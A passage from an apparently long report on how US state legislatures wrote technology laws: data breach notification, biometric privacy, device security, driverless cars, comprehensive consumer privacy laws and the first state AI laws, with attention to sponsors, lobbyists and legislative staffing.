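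Improving the original law took more persistence than copying it. By 2009 Simitian, now a state senator, wanted to require companies to include specified information in their notices and send the state a copy. Nearly a dozen other states already regulated the content of notices. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger vetoed versions of the bill in 2008, 2009 and 2010, according to *SB 24* (2011), from Simitian's office. Governor Jerry Brown signed it in 2011. The law requires companies to send the attorney general a copy of the notice when a breach affects more than 500 Californians.

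In late 2012, as he was leaving office, Simitian told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he hoped others would take up the subject. California still had no fixed deadline for breach notices. Google waited from March to October 2018 to disclose a breach affecting half a million accounts, according to a California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis of a 2019 bill that proposed a 45-day deadline. The state set a 30-day deadline in 2025 (Tech Policy Press, 2025).

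### Whether breach notices reduced identity theft

Counting breaches is a poor way to judge these laws. A notice law makes companies report incidents they would once have kept quiet, so the number of known breaches can rise even while security improves. Romanosky and colleagues therefore measured identity theft, using monthly complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that they obtained through a freedom-of-information request. They grouped the complaints into half-years from 2002 to 2009, which gave 800 observations (50 states × 16 half-years). Their regression used a separate baseline for each state and each year, in effect comparing identity theft in a state after its law passed with the state's own past and the national trend. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 5.7 percent on average.

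That figure is uncertain because victims report these thefts themselves, and most don't know how the thief got their data. In one FTC survey, 12 percent traced the theft to dealings with a company and 56 percent could not name a cause. A notice may also lead people to complain to the FTC when they otherwise wouldn't have, which would hide part of the benefit.

Later studies disagree. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) compared states before and after adoption and found no fall in the number or size of breaches. The reporting problem could explain that result, but it less easily explains their other finding, that misuse of data after a breach did not decline in the longer term either. Vaaler and Greenwood suspect inconsistent standards and poor publicity are to blame.

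*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work* (Kesari, 2024) argues against treating the laws as a single policy and sorts them by what they require. According to the abstract, which Public Citizen reprinted, laws that required only notice to consumers had a small effect, while laws that also required notice to regulators cut identity theft reports by about 10 percent. If that is right, the regulator notice that Simitian needed four attempts to pass in California did more good than the consumer notice, which was easier for other states to copy.

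### Illinois and the price of "each violation"

In 2008 Illinois passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires private companies to inform people in writing and get their consent before collecting fingerprints, face scans and similar data. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, led the effort. The immediate cause was the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a company that let grocery customers pay with a fingerprint, which left it unclear what would happen to the prints. Senator Terry Link and Representative Kathleen Ryg sponsored the bill, which originally covered public agencies as well as companies. It passed both chambers unanimously, the Senate in April and the House in May, and Lincoln Daily News found no record of floor debate in either.

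The act attracted little notice for years because few companies used the technology. Then employers began recording working hours with fingerprint clocks, and software began recognizing faces in photographs. People have filed more than 2,000 lawsuits under the act since 2018, according to Biometric Update. Facebook paid $650 million in 2020 to settle the claims of over a million Illinois residents.

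The act let a person recover a fixed sum for "each violation" but did not define a violation. A violation could be a company's failure to get a worker's consent, which happens once, or every scan made without that consent. A worker who clocks in and out by fingerprint 250 days a year makes 500 scans, so under the second reading a year of work produces 500 violations instead of one. In 2023, in a case brought by a White Castle employee who had worked for the restaurant chain since 2004, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a new claim arises with every scan. In 2024 the legislature made its first major change to the act in sixteen years, so that repeated scans of one person by the same company using the same method count as a single violation when damages are calculated.

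A legislature can reasonably choose severe damages, which are probably why large companies took this law seriously. But Illinois legislators didn't discuss damages per scan, and nothing suggests they chose them deliberately. Illinois has a full-time legislature with enough staff, but the bill had no opponent. In California, the mutual funds had searched the draft for wording that would cost them money. In Illinois, the best-known company in the business was bankrupt, and most of the employers who would later pay had not yet bought a fingerprint clock.

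Private lawsuits allowed the act to be enforced without an agency or a budget. They also made its ambiguity expensive, because thousands of plaintiffs had a reason to press for the costlier reading, while an attorney general might have settled for the milder one. Other states did not adopt everything in the Illinois law. Fifteen years after the act passed, Lincoln Daily News still described it as the strongest biometric law in the country.

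### Security standards written elsewhere

Breach notification laws set out what a company must do after an intrusion. Laws that prescribe how to prevent one are harder to draft, because good security differs between a bank and a small shop and changes every year. In 2017 and 2018, states tried several ways to avoid writing the security standard themselves.

California's SB 327, sponsored by Senator Hannah-Beth Jackson, and the nearly identical AB 1906 require makers of internet-connected devices to include "reasonable" security features suited to the device and the data it holds. The legislature left much of the work of defining "reasonable" to the courts, but it gave one concrete example. A device meets the standard if it makes its owner set up a new means of authentication before first use. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2018) described this as the first state law of its kind. Only public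 lawyers, such as the attorney general and district attorneys, can enforce it. Some critics called it too vague, according to Traub Lieberman. It is also narrower than the 2017 version, which would have added disclosure and consent duties, as Kelley Drye noted. Jackson's bill passed the Assembly by 53 to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 9, after about six minutes on the two floors combined.

Ohio's SB 220 refers to standards that specialists had already written. A business that follows a recognized cybersecurity framework, such as the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology's, can cite this as a defense if someone sues it over a data breach. The law does not require businesses to adopt a framework. The bill listed eight frameworks when it was introduced, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association (2018), and ten by the time it passed the Senate.

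The idea for Ohio's data protection bill may have come from two groups. The Ohio Attorney General (2018) presented the bill as the first product of CyberOhio, an initiative the office started in 2016 partly to draft legislation. The bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Hackett, came from the insurance business and told Richard Weiner that a national council of insurance legislators had asked him to take the lead. Weiner (2018), in *Ohio passes first-in-the-nation data protection law*, credits most of the work to Hackett's staff, particularly an aide named Stephanie Kaylor.

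Ohio borrowed existing frameworks instead of defining good security itself, but it still had to write the legal consequence of following them, and that part of the text was weak. The law entitles a business to an "affirmative defense" without saying what effect that has at trial. Hackett and his cosponsor, Kevin Bacon, both accepted that the wording might not give businesses the safe harbor they had first intended. Bacon, a lawyer, expected future legislation to fix any weaknesses that court cases exposed, but term limits would remove him from the Senate at the end of that year, so another legislator would have to take up the work.

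Insurance regulators went further and supplied a whole statute, the *Insurance Data Security Model Law*, which the National Association of Insurance Commissioners wrote in 2017. South Carolina adopted it first, in 2018, according to Continuum GRC (2019), a compliance firm, and a year later more states were passing versions of it or their own equivalents. This kind of model bill avoids a common weakness of borrowed text because the people who wrote it run the agencies that will enforce it, and every state already has such an agency.

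All these methods have the drawback that the legislature loses control. A legislature that names an outside framework depends on a body it does not supervise to keep the framework sound, and members who have never studied the framework can't easily tell whether its requirements are too weak. For a legislature with a handful of staff, this is still likely to be less risky than writing its own security rules.

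### Google and Nevada's driverless cars

Google initiated Nevada's 2011 driverless-car law, AB 511, and its staff stayed involved until the rules were finished. In January 2011 David Goldwater, a former Nevada legislator turned lobbyist, met a leader of Google's self-driving car project at a trade show in Las Vegas. He advised Google to start in Nevada, where the legislature prefers light regulation, and leave California for later. Google hired him. Pritchard (2014), in *How Google got states to legalize driverless cars*, reports that the company thought its cars were almost certainly illegal and feared that legislators would act only after a bad accident. But Ryan Calo, a Stanford legal scholar, wrote in *Nevada Governor Signs Driverless Car Bill Into Law* (2011) that he knew of no statute that prohibited such cars.

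The Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2011) cover the April 7 hearing on the bill, a committee bill that combined unrelated requests about parking for electric cars and about autonomous vehicles. No legislator presented it. A lobbyist for General Motors explained the parking request, and Goldwater explained the one on autonomous vehicles. A policy analyst and a lawyer from the legislature's staff attended, but the minutes record no question or comment from either on this bill. Nobody testified against it.

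The members found drafting problems on their own. Jason Frierson asked why the Department of Transportation would set insurance requirements when the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) handled every other vehicle, and Goldwater attributed this to drafting. Frierson also noticed that the bill directed the DMV to "provide for" testing, which could mean that the state had to run the tests. Randy Kirner asked whether the company would commit to developing the technology in Nevada. Goldwater replied that it was hard to commit to being anywhere.

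AB 511 also contained an early legal definition of artificial intelligence, the use of computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings" (Calo, 2011, *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars*). This definition arguably covers a pocket calculator, but its breadth did little harm because the bill used the term only to describe a car that drives itself. In a law that regulated AI itself, the same definition would have covered most software.

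The bill passed by 36 to 6 in the Assembly and 20 to 1 in the Senate, and left the difficult decisions to the DMV. At the hearing, the department had offered an amendment that replaced a new class of driver's license with a simple endorsement and moved the start date to March 2012. It said that with those changes it would need no extra money, but writing the rules cost about $200,000. According to Pritchard, Bruce Breslow, the DMV's director, shelved other projects and shifted funds to avoid asking for more. Carrying out a bill that had appeared to need no new money therefore depended on one enthusiastic official who could find it elsewhere.

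DMV staff had a few months to regulate a technology they didn't know. Google, which the rules would cover, gave the department expertise it could not have hired in time. The company sent one of its lawyers, David Estrada, to the DMV's meetings in Carson City, and Breslow credited him with making the rules much shorter and less onerous. Carmakers, insurers, universities and police also took part, according to Lake Tahoe News (2012). But Bryant Walker Smith, a Stanford specialist in the subject, recalled a session at which Google, rather than the DMV, responded to the car industry's suggestions.

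Google then repeated the approach in California. Senator Alex Padilla, who has an engineering degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agreed to sponsor a bill in January 2012 and said that Nevada's example helped him persuade colleagues. California's larger legislature examined the bill more closely. Howard Posner, the Assembly Transportation Committee staffer who analyzed it, objected to allowing cars with no human inside before the technology could handle it. He was told that Padilla didn't want the change, and concluded that Google didn't want it. Padilla says his office made the decisions. The governor signed the bill at Google's headquarters that September. Posner had the time and knowledge to find the problem, but he could only advise the committee, and the decision was the sponsor's.

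By November 2017, 21 states had passed laws on autonomous vehicles, according to *Research Brief on Autonomous Vehicles* (Stinnesbeck, 2017), from Nevada's legislative researchers. Some of these laws only commissioned a study. Nevada revised its law that year with AB 69, which allowed fully driverless cars that can stop safely on their own after a failure and required companies to report certain crashes during testing. It also protected carmakers from liability for damage caused by other companies' unauthorized modifications. Carmakers had asked California for similar protection in 2012 but lost to the trial lawyers. They didn't get it in Nevada in 2011 because AB 511 passed before they could influence it.

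## Consumer privacy laws, 2018 to 2024

Comprehensive consumer privacy laws regulate what a company does with the personal data it holds. They are much longer and harder to write than breach-notice laws, which apply after a company has lost control of personal data. California passed the first comprehensive law in 2018, and eighteen more states had passed one by the end of 2024. Several of the sponsors later wrote AI bills.

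### What a comprehensive privacy law contains

These laws are more alike than different, according to *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (Solove, 2026). In nearly all of them, a company must tell people what data it collects and why. Consumers can see their data, correct it, delete it and take a copy elsewhere. They can also opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data and some kinds of profiling (automated predictions about a person). Most of the laws require consent for sensitive data, and most exempt small businesses. The attorney general usually enforces the law, and many states give a company a "right to cure", meaning 30 to 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty.

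Legislators have fought mainly over the private right of action and data minimization. A private right of action lets people sue a company themselves instead of waiting for the attorney general to act. Data minimization limits what a company may collect. Under the mild version, a company may collect whatever it needs for the purposes it has disclosed, so a flashlight app could record users' locations for advertising if its privacy policy said so. Under the strict version, which Maryland adopted, a company may collect only what it needs to provide the product the customer asked for, so the flashlight app could not record locations.

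Counts of these laws vary slightly. CCIA (2026) lists 23 states as of November 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Vermont Enacts Comprehensive Consumer Privacy Law* (2026) describes Vermont as the 24th state, while the law firm Snell & Wilmer's *Vermont Data Privacy and Online Surveillance Act* (2026) describes it as the 21st. Florida probably explains part of the difference. *The State of Privacy* (2025), a scorecard by the advocacy groups EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund, excludes the state because its law covers only companies with more than $1 billion in revenue.

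The table compares seven states, with professionalism ranks from Squire's 2021 index. An unusually long session in 2020 inflates Vermont's rank.

| State and year of law | Rank | Prime sponsor | Sessions needed | Source of the text | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 | 1 | Ed Chau | One (about a week) | Deal over a ballot measure | 2020 ballot measure; 2023 data broker law |
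| Virginia, 2021 | 38 | David Marsden | One (about six weeks) | Amazon, using Washington State's bill | Rules on children's data |
| Colorado, 2021 | 19 | Robert Rodriguez, Paul Lundeen | One | Washington State's bill | Rules on biometric and minors' data |
| Connecticut, 2022 | 26 | James Maroney | Four, from 2019 | Close to Virginia's law, with additions | 2023, 2025 and 2026 |
| Montana, 2023 | Bottom five | Daniel Zolnikov | One | Connecticut's law | Stricter rules in 2025 |
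| Texas, 2023 | 27 | Giovanni Capriglione | Three, from 2019 | Virginia's law, with changes | Minor |
| Vermont, 2026 | 15 | Monique Priestley (2024 bill); Alison Clarkson and others (2026 law) | Veto in 2024, law in 2026 | Connecticut's law as amended in 2025 | Not yet in force |

### California's deal with Alastair Mactaggart

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer who held no public office, was the person most responsible for California's law. He paid for a privacy initiative and collected enough signatures to put it on the November 2018 ballot. He offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed an acceptable law before the June deadline for changing the ballot. Legislators put new text into AB 375, an existing bill by Assembly member Ed Chau, and the governor signed it about a week later. Companies that disliked the bill still had reason to prefer it to the initiative,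 because California's legislature cannot freely amend a law that voters have passed.

The short schedule gave lobbyists and drafters equally little time. Reuters reviewed hundreds of Amazon's internal documents for *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* (2021). Amazon had opposed the bill, particularly consumers' right to see their data. In a strategy document written after the law passed, Amazon admitted that such trends had "caught us by surprise". In 2020 it began letting customers nationwide request their data, so one state's law had changed a national company's practice, as had happened with breach notices.

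Haste also left errors in the 2018 law, which the legislature corrected in September 2018 and again in 2019, before the law took effect in January 2020. In November 2020 voters approved a further Mactaggart measure, which created an independent privacy agency with rule-making power and barred the legislature from weakening the law. It also closed a gap that had let companies share data for targeted advertising without technically selling it. The 2018 law therefore does poorly on the check for emergency rewrites, although California had the staff to keep revising it. Champions in about half the states could not copy Mactaggart's method, because citizens there cannot put a statute on the ballot.

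### Washington's bill failed at home and spread elsewhere

Reuven Carlyle, a Seattle Democrat and technology entrepreneur, pursued the Washington Privacy Act in the state Senate every session from 2019 to 2022, but it never became law. In 2019 many people assumed it would pass. Democrats controlled the whole state government, technology companies supported the bill, and the Senate approved it almost unanimously. House members then proposed stronger consumer protections, including stricter duties on facial recognition, and did not vote before the April deadline, according to Smith (2019) in *Washington State Fails to Enact Privacy Act*.

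In 2020 the House added a private right of action and passed its version 56 to 41, according to IAPP's *Washington Privacy Act fails for second time*. Carlyle wanted only the attorney general to enforce the law, and he attributed the impasse to that disagreement in Washington Senate Democrats' *Carlyle issues statement on Washington Privacy Act* (2020). The following year the Senate passed the bill 48 to 1 but the House did not, according to *Washington & Florida Privacy Bills Die on the Vine This Week* (2021) from RILA, a retailers' trade group.

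In *Rep. Shelley Kloba statement on Legislature declining to adopt the inadequate Washington Privacy Act*, Kloba, a House Democrat, explained that opponents objected to a private right of action without compensation and to an unlimited right for companies to cure violations. Halpert and Kersul, writing from the industry's side in *The Washington Privacy Act goes 0 for 3*, pointed instead to the strength of the interest groups, with business on one side and privacy advocates and trial lawyers on the other. In 2022 a rival House bill allowed private lawsuits, and both bills died on March 10, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2022).

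Carlyle could get legislation passed. His renewable hydrogen bill became law that same month, according to Bill Sponsor's *Reuven Carlyle*. On privacy, he had near-unanimous support in his own chamber, friendly companies and four years to work, but he could not persuade a House majority that wanted something he opposed.

Carlyle did not run again in 2022. The next year the legislature passed the My Health My Data Act, which protects consumer health data and lets people sue. House members had demanded that kind of enforcement, so a sponsor who accepted lawsuits might have passed a broader law earlier. But the US Supreme Court had ended the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022, which made health data a much more urgent subject in Democratic states. The act covers only health data, and Carlyle's departure did not end the deadlock over a comprehensive law, which Washington still lacked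 in November 2026.

His bill had far more influence elsewhere. The Future of Privacy Forum, the non-profit that surveyed AI bills, still calls the structure shared by most state privacy laws the Washington Privacy Act framework. According to EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund, lobbyists for companies including Amazon, Comcast and Microsoft worked to weaken the bill in 2019 and then urged other states to adopt it.

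### Virginia's law passed in six weeks

Virginia used that text in 2021. EFF, a digital rights group, wrote during the session that the state's two matching bills were based on Washington's and that Microsoft and Amazon had testified for them. Senator David Marsden, a Democrat, carried the Senate version and confirmed to Reuters that Amazon had drafted it. A contract lobbyist for the company had given him the text. Marsden had earlier passed an Amazon-drafted bill on small delivery vehicles, and thought that was why the company came back to him.

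The claim about authorship is strong because the sponsor confirmed it. The effect of the company's money is less clear. Amazon's political donations in Virginia rose from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020, but the state was also competing for Amazon's second headquarters and its data centers, and many legislators already favored the company. Amazon did not comment on the drafting. It said it supported the law because the law gave businesses certainty and protected consumers, and it called the premise of the Reuters investigation flawed.

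Amazon referred Marsden to Stacey Gray of the Future of Privacy Forum, so he did not have to master the subject himself. At a hearing, he called her his "phone-a-friend" for colleagues' questions. Amazon had budgeted $100,000 for the forum in 2018, and Marsden said Amazon had told him it was a donor. Gray replied that the forum worked independently and had more than 200 donors. In a better-staffed legislature, a research office would give members this kind of help.

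Leonard Bennett, a lawyer who advises the National Consumer Law Center, told Reuters that nobody had consulted consumer groups about Virginia's bill and that they learned of it shortly before it passed. In February, the Consumer Federation of America's *Virginia Legislature, Ignoring Consumer Groups, Steamrolls Bad Privacy Bill toward Enactment* (2021) argued that the bill would entrench the existing system of corporate data collection. The bill met little opposition, as the Illinois biometric law had, but in Virginia the affected companies had written the text.

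### Copying the text did not guarantee passage

By April 2021, 14 states had privacy bills that followed Virginia's framework or were weaker, according to The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws*. But by the end of 2022, only Colorado, Utah and Connecticut had joined California and Virginia in enacting privacy laws. Ready-made text evidently saved drafting time but did not secure enough votes. Wisconsin's lower house passed a near-copy of the Virginia law on a party-line vote in February 2022, but the bill died in the state Senate. A bill that passed Indiana's Senate unanimously that month also failed, and Indiana did not enact a law until 2023.

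Issue One's *Laboratories of Capture* (2023), an advocacy report on seven states, found that lobbyists routinely supplied complete bills and "technical" amendments close to Virginia's text. Sponsors could still choose how much of this language to accept. Utah adopted an even narrower version of Virginia's law, covering only companies with revenue above $25 million. Colorado let its attorney general write rules, and the office used that power to define manipulative website design and specify how companies must recognize an opt-out signal, a browser setting that tells every site not to sell the user's data.

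Connecticut's first bill, introduced in 2019, included a private right of action, as did Senator Bob Duff's 2020 version. Senator James Maroney had a large part in writing the version that passed in 2022, according to Bracy in *US state AI legislation in 2025*. That version dropped the right to sue but required companies to honor opt-out signals. Supporters of private lawsuits gave way in Connecticut but not in Washington, which also had a Democratic hybrid legislature and also began work on a privacy bill in 2019.

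Connecticut also kept improving its law. Legislators added protections for minors and health data in 2023. In February 2024 the attorney general told them that the exemptions for non-profits, banks and health organizations were too broad and that the definition of biometric data was too narrow. Amendments in 2025 let people question some automated decisions made about them and required companies to assess the risks of such profiling. More amendments followed in 2026. Maroney, who also took up AI legislation, remained in the Senate throughout. A sponsor who stays in office can use what the enforcer learns to improve the law, and measures of the original law will not capture those improvements.

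A technology lobbyist told Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator in Montana, that the Connecticut model was too hard for companies to comply with and that Montana should use something closer to Virginia's. Zolnikov then heard the same lobbyist tell Maryland legislators that the industry would be happy with the Connecticut model, and he strengthened the Montana bill. Montana's legislature has one of the smallest staffs in the country, but an attentive member could notice the contradiction without staff help.

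Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative in Texas who later carried the state's main AI bill, introduced a privacy bill in 2019. The version that passed did little more than revise the breach-notice rules and create an advisory council to study privacy. Texas did not pass a comprehensive privacy law until 2023, two regular sessions later. Unlike Virginia's law, it requires companies to honor opt-out signals, but EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund criticize its exemptions for entire industries.

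### Sponsors who wanted stricter laws

Senator Whitney Westerfield, a Kentucky Republican, spent several years promoting a strict bill with a private right of action. The state Senate passed it in 2023, but Kentucky enacted a Virginia-style law in 2024. Westerfield said that everyone told him to follow Virginia and "no one could explain why Virginia was the model". He also said the state's Chamber of Commerce was working against the bill in the House while he was still trying to get it out of the Senate.

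In Maine, Representative Maggie O'Neil's bill competed with one that followed Connecticut's law. The Judiciary Committee compared the two over more than 30 hours of work sessions and chose O'Neil's, after removing its private right of action. The bill passed the House in 2024 but fell a few votes short in the Senate. By then O'Neil had reached Maine's term limit. She hoped that committee members who had spent those hours on the bills would continue the work, but Maine still had no comprehensive privacy law in November 2026. Her departure may have prevented one from passing, though her bill had also failed while she was in office.

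Maryland passed a strict privacy law in 2024 under Sara Love's leadership. Love said that an industry coalition had sent back the whole bill rewritten to match Virginia's or Delaware's, and that heavy lobbying had made her colleagues more determined. The law bans the sale of sensitive data. California's governor vetoed a separate bill with such a ban in 2026, calling it "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

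Vermont's Monique Priestley tried to overcome the lobbyists' advantage by having sponsors from different states share what they knew. In April 2024, while her bill was pending, she invited legislators from Maine, Maryland, Oklahoma, Kentucky and Montana to testify to a House committee. Members of both parties described nearly identical tactics, including having trade groups speak in public so that the largest companies did not have to. Politico later obtained an email in which a lobbyist for the State Privacy and Security Coalition, an industry group, organized opposition by Vermont business groups. The lobbyist held weekly calls with those groups until the session ended.

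The House passed Priestley's bill unanimously. It combined strict data minimization, a ban on selling sensitive data, a limited private right of action and design rules for websites that children use. Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, vetoed it that June. He was the first governor to veto a comprehensive privacy bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026). The House voted to override the veto, but the Senate fell a few votes short.

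Vermont enacted the children's design rules in 2025 and a comprehensive privacy law in 2026. The 2026 law omits strict data minimization and private lawsuits, leaving enforcement solely to the attorney general. Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to consumer data privacy and online surveillance* (2026) lists six senators as sponsors. Priestley is not listed, but this was a Senate bill and she sits in the House. The House commerce committee heard many witnesses on the bill.

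The Future of Privacy Forum ranks Vermont's law among the broadest state privacy laws, partly because it covers companies that handle the data of as few as 35,000 people. That is 5.4 percent of the state's population, according to LaCasse's *Vermont becomes 23rd state to enact consumer privacy law*. But EPIC and Consumer Reports urged legislators to vote against the bill, according to EPIC's *Vermont Governor Signs Data Privacy Bill* (2026). Snell & Wilmer describes the final text as friendlier to business than earlier drafts, after business groups pushed for it to align with neighboring states' laws. The legislature recorded that it would consider allowing private lawsuits if the attorney general did not get enough money to enforce the law.

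### Whether champions produced better laws

The scorecard by EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund graded the 19 laws in force or awaiting their start date in December 2024. None earned an A, and nine received an F. An earlier edition had failed half of the 14 laws it covered, as The Record's *State privacy laws have been crippled by big tech, new report says* reported. The 2025 points line up closely with legislative professionalism in the best-known states:

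| State | Professionalism rank, 2021 | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| California | 1 | 69 |
| Colorado | 19 | 42 |
| Connecticut | 26 | 22 |
| Texas | 27 | 15 |
| Virginia | 38 | 11 |
| Utah | 46 | 6 |
| Montana | Bottom five | 20 |
| New Hampshire | Bottom five | 22 |

The points fall in the same order as the ranks down to Utah. Montana and New Hampshire, which both borrowed from Connecticut, break the pattern. New Hampshire did about as well as Connecticut by copying most of Connecticut's law. The choice of template therefore seems to matter more than the copying state's own staff, although eight states are too few to prove it.

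Party control explains even more. The nine laws from states where Republicans held most legislative seats average about 12 points, and the ten from states with Democratic majorities average about 35. Montana's law scored 8 points above the Republican average, and Connecticut's scored about 12 below the Democratic one. Zolnikov therefore seems to have improved his state's law more than Maroney did, at least as first passed. The average score also rose from about 17 for the seven laws of 2023 to 27 for the seven of 2024. Sponsors were sharing information by then, which may have helped, but a different mix of states could also have raised the average.

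The scorecard measures strictness more than competence. The private right of action and data minimization account for 28 of the 100 points, so a legislature that rejects both loses those points however carefully it drafts the rest. The authors call enforcement money vital but award no points for it, because states fund enforcement in too many different ways to compare. Virginia's F shows that its law requires little of companies, but not that the definitions are unclear or the duties unworkable. The law took effect in 2023 without an emergency rewrite.

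CCIA replies that the main problem is not strictness but differences between the states in definitions, exemptions and consent rules. It says these differences raise costs for national companies and that Congress should set a single standard. Those costs are a good reason to copy another state's definitions but a weaker reason to copy the mildest duties, because a company can meet the stricter of two duties everywhere. Zolnikov's experience further weakens the case for copying the mildest duties. Connecticut had already enacted its law when the lobbyist steered Montana away from it, so Montana would have gained consistency by adopting it.

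### How much depended on the sponsor

Legislatures with more staff were not more likely to pass comprehensive privacy laws. By November 2026, only one of the ten legislatures that NCSL classes as full-time, California's, had passed one, compared with 17 of the 26 hybrid legislatures and 5 of the 14 part-time ones. New York and Illinois had not, despite having some of the largest legislative staffs in the country. Large states attract organized lobbies on every side, which probably makes compromise harder, as it did in Washington.

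Individual sponsors mattered least where the industry wanted the law. Virginia's bill had a House sponsor as well as Marsden, whom Amazon chose because he had been useful before. If he had declined, the company could probably have found another member. Texas and Connecticut are harder to judge because Capriglione and Maroney spent years on their bills. But companies were offering acceptable text to every state, so someone else might well have passed something similar a session or two later. Capriglione and Maroney may mainly have affected when the laws passed.

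Sponsors had more influence on the content of a law when they refused the text they were offered. Zolnikov refused it in one of the least-staffed legislatures in the country, and Love in a better-resourced one. Westerfield, O'Neil and Priestley also refused it, but none of them got the law they had written. These five are known because they testified or because advocates praised them, so their results don't show how often such sponsors succeed, but the group includes defeated sponsors, whom accounts of successful laws leave out.

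## The first AI laws and the statistical studies of AI bills, 2018 to 2025

A few legislatures passed the first laws on AI itself while sponsors in Connecticut, Texas and elsewhere were still working on privacy bills. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) identifies 19 such measures from 2019 to 2022, excluding those on self-driving cars and data privacy. Thirteen created study groups, promoted AI or added to the state's own expertise, and only six regulated anyone. The study follows five of the six through hearings, floor debates and votes. It leaves out the sixth, an Alabama law on facial recognition, partly because too few of the legislature's records were available. Research that relies on such records may often miss the states with the fewest staff.

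### Risk scores in Idaho

Idaho acted first, in 2019, with a law on pretrial risk scoring software, which courts use to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Representative Chaney, a Republican, introduced HB 118, which required proof that such tools were free of bias. Jeff Clayton, who directed the American Bail Coalition, a trade group of companies that insure bail bonds, took a central part in drafting and amending the bill. The coalition's members earn money when defendants have to post bail, so software that helps judges release people without bail threatens their business.

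The bill nearly failed because of its bias requirement. At the committee hearing, Representative Hartgen denied that the software was biased. Mark Manweiler, speaking for the state's criminal defense lawyers, argued that money bail was the real source of unfairness and called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". Chaney and Clayton then argued instead that the public should be able to see how the software worked, whatever members thought about bias. A computer science professor's testimony helped, as did an ACLU representative's account of a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions, a case that interested members who had opposed the bill.

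The committee narrowly approved the bill. Legislators then removed the bias requirement and passed the rest unanimously. The law opens all documents about the software to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets.

Chaney presented the bill as a government technology issue, on which members had few fixed opinions, and kept it away from the older dispute over criminal justice. Jacobson and colleagues call this tactic "subsystem shopping", which means attaching a new issue to whichever policy field has the easiest politics.

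The amendment probably also made the law more workable, because a court can publish documents but would have had trouble proving that software is free of bias. Idaho's members have no personal aides, and Clayton supplied much of the expertise, as Google's staff had in Nevada. Chaney still mattered, because his concession turned a narrow committee vote into a unanimous one. But a well-organized industry backed the idea, and Clayton could presumably have looked for another sponsor.

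### Hiring in Illinois

In the same year, Illinois passed the first state law on AI in hiring. HB 2557 requires employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review a recorded interview. The House labor committee approved it without debate or testimony. At one House hearing, three people registered their support, two of them from the Chamber of Commerce. On the floor, Representative Williams, a Democrat, said that members of both parties could accept a duty to notify people about any technology. Representative Flowers, also a Democrat, objected that notification might do nothing about racial discrimination while giving employers cover to use AI.

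Legislators addressed discrimination again in 2021 with an amendment, HB 53. Under it, employers that rely solely on AI to choose applicants for in-person interviews must report the race and ethnicity of applicants, interviewees and hires to a state agency. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended the amendment as "dipping our toe in the water", with no fee or certification, but a small group of Republicans voted against it.

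HB 53 does badly on two of the checks for a competent law. It contains no enforcement provisions, and the word "solely" lets employers avoid its requirements with a manager's token approval, as the first part of California's No Robo Bosses bill does. Illinois has one of the best-staffed legislatures in the country, so a lack of drafters can't explain these weaknesses. Wheeler's defense of the bill suggests that its supporters kept it mild to win votes.

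### Insurance and facial recognition in Colorado

Colorado regulated two uses of AI a year apart. In 2021 its legislature passed SB 169 along party lines. The law requires insurers to test their pricing systems for discrimination and report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for drastic changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified.

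In 2022, SB 113 paused purchases of facial recognition systems by police and public schools, set interim rules and created a working group to write better ones. It was in some ways tougher than the insurance bill, yet some of the Republicans who had fought that bill voted for it. Six academics testified or wrote in its favor. Only two witnesses opposed it, from the Security Industry Association and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company founded in 2017 that had little lobbying experience. Users of the technology disagreed. A representative of the police chiefs' association wanted a pause until good rules existed, while the director of a state information-sharing consortium argued that the systems could improve public safety.

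Colorado's legislative staff probably changed little in a year, so staffing is a poor explanation for the difference between the votes. Jacobson and colleagues emphasize the academics' involvement and the choice of subject, since a bill that covered schools as well as police did not look like an ordinary dispute about crime. But SB 113 restricted public bodies, while SB 169 restricted private companies with established lobbyists, so Republicans might have split over SB 113 even without the academics.

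The researchers studied only enacted bills, because these leave fuller records, and they acknowledge that this limits their findings. Like Chaney, other sponsors may have retreated from bias to transparency, but their bills may still have failed. The study is therefore better evidence of how sponsors win votes than of how often a skilled sponsor succeeds.

### An experiment and a survey

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, two of the three researchers, also tested how legislators respond to attempts to interest them in AI. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), they worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. They sent each office one of six versions at random. Each version emphasized either technological competition or ethics, and contained a story about AI, expert information or, as a control, only a description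 of the think tank. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a faulty facial recognition match. The researchers counted clicks on the linked material, webinar registrations and webinar attendance.

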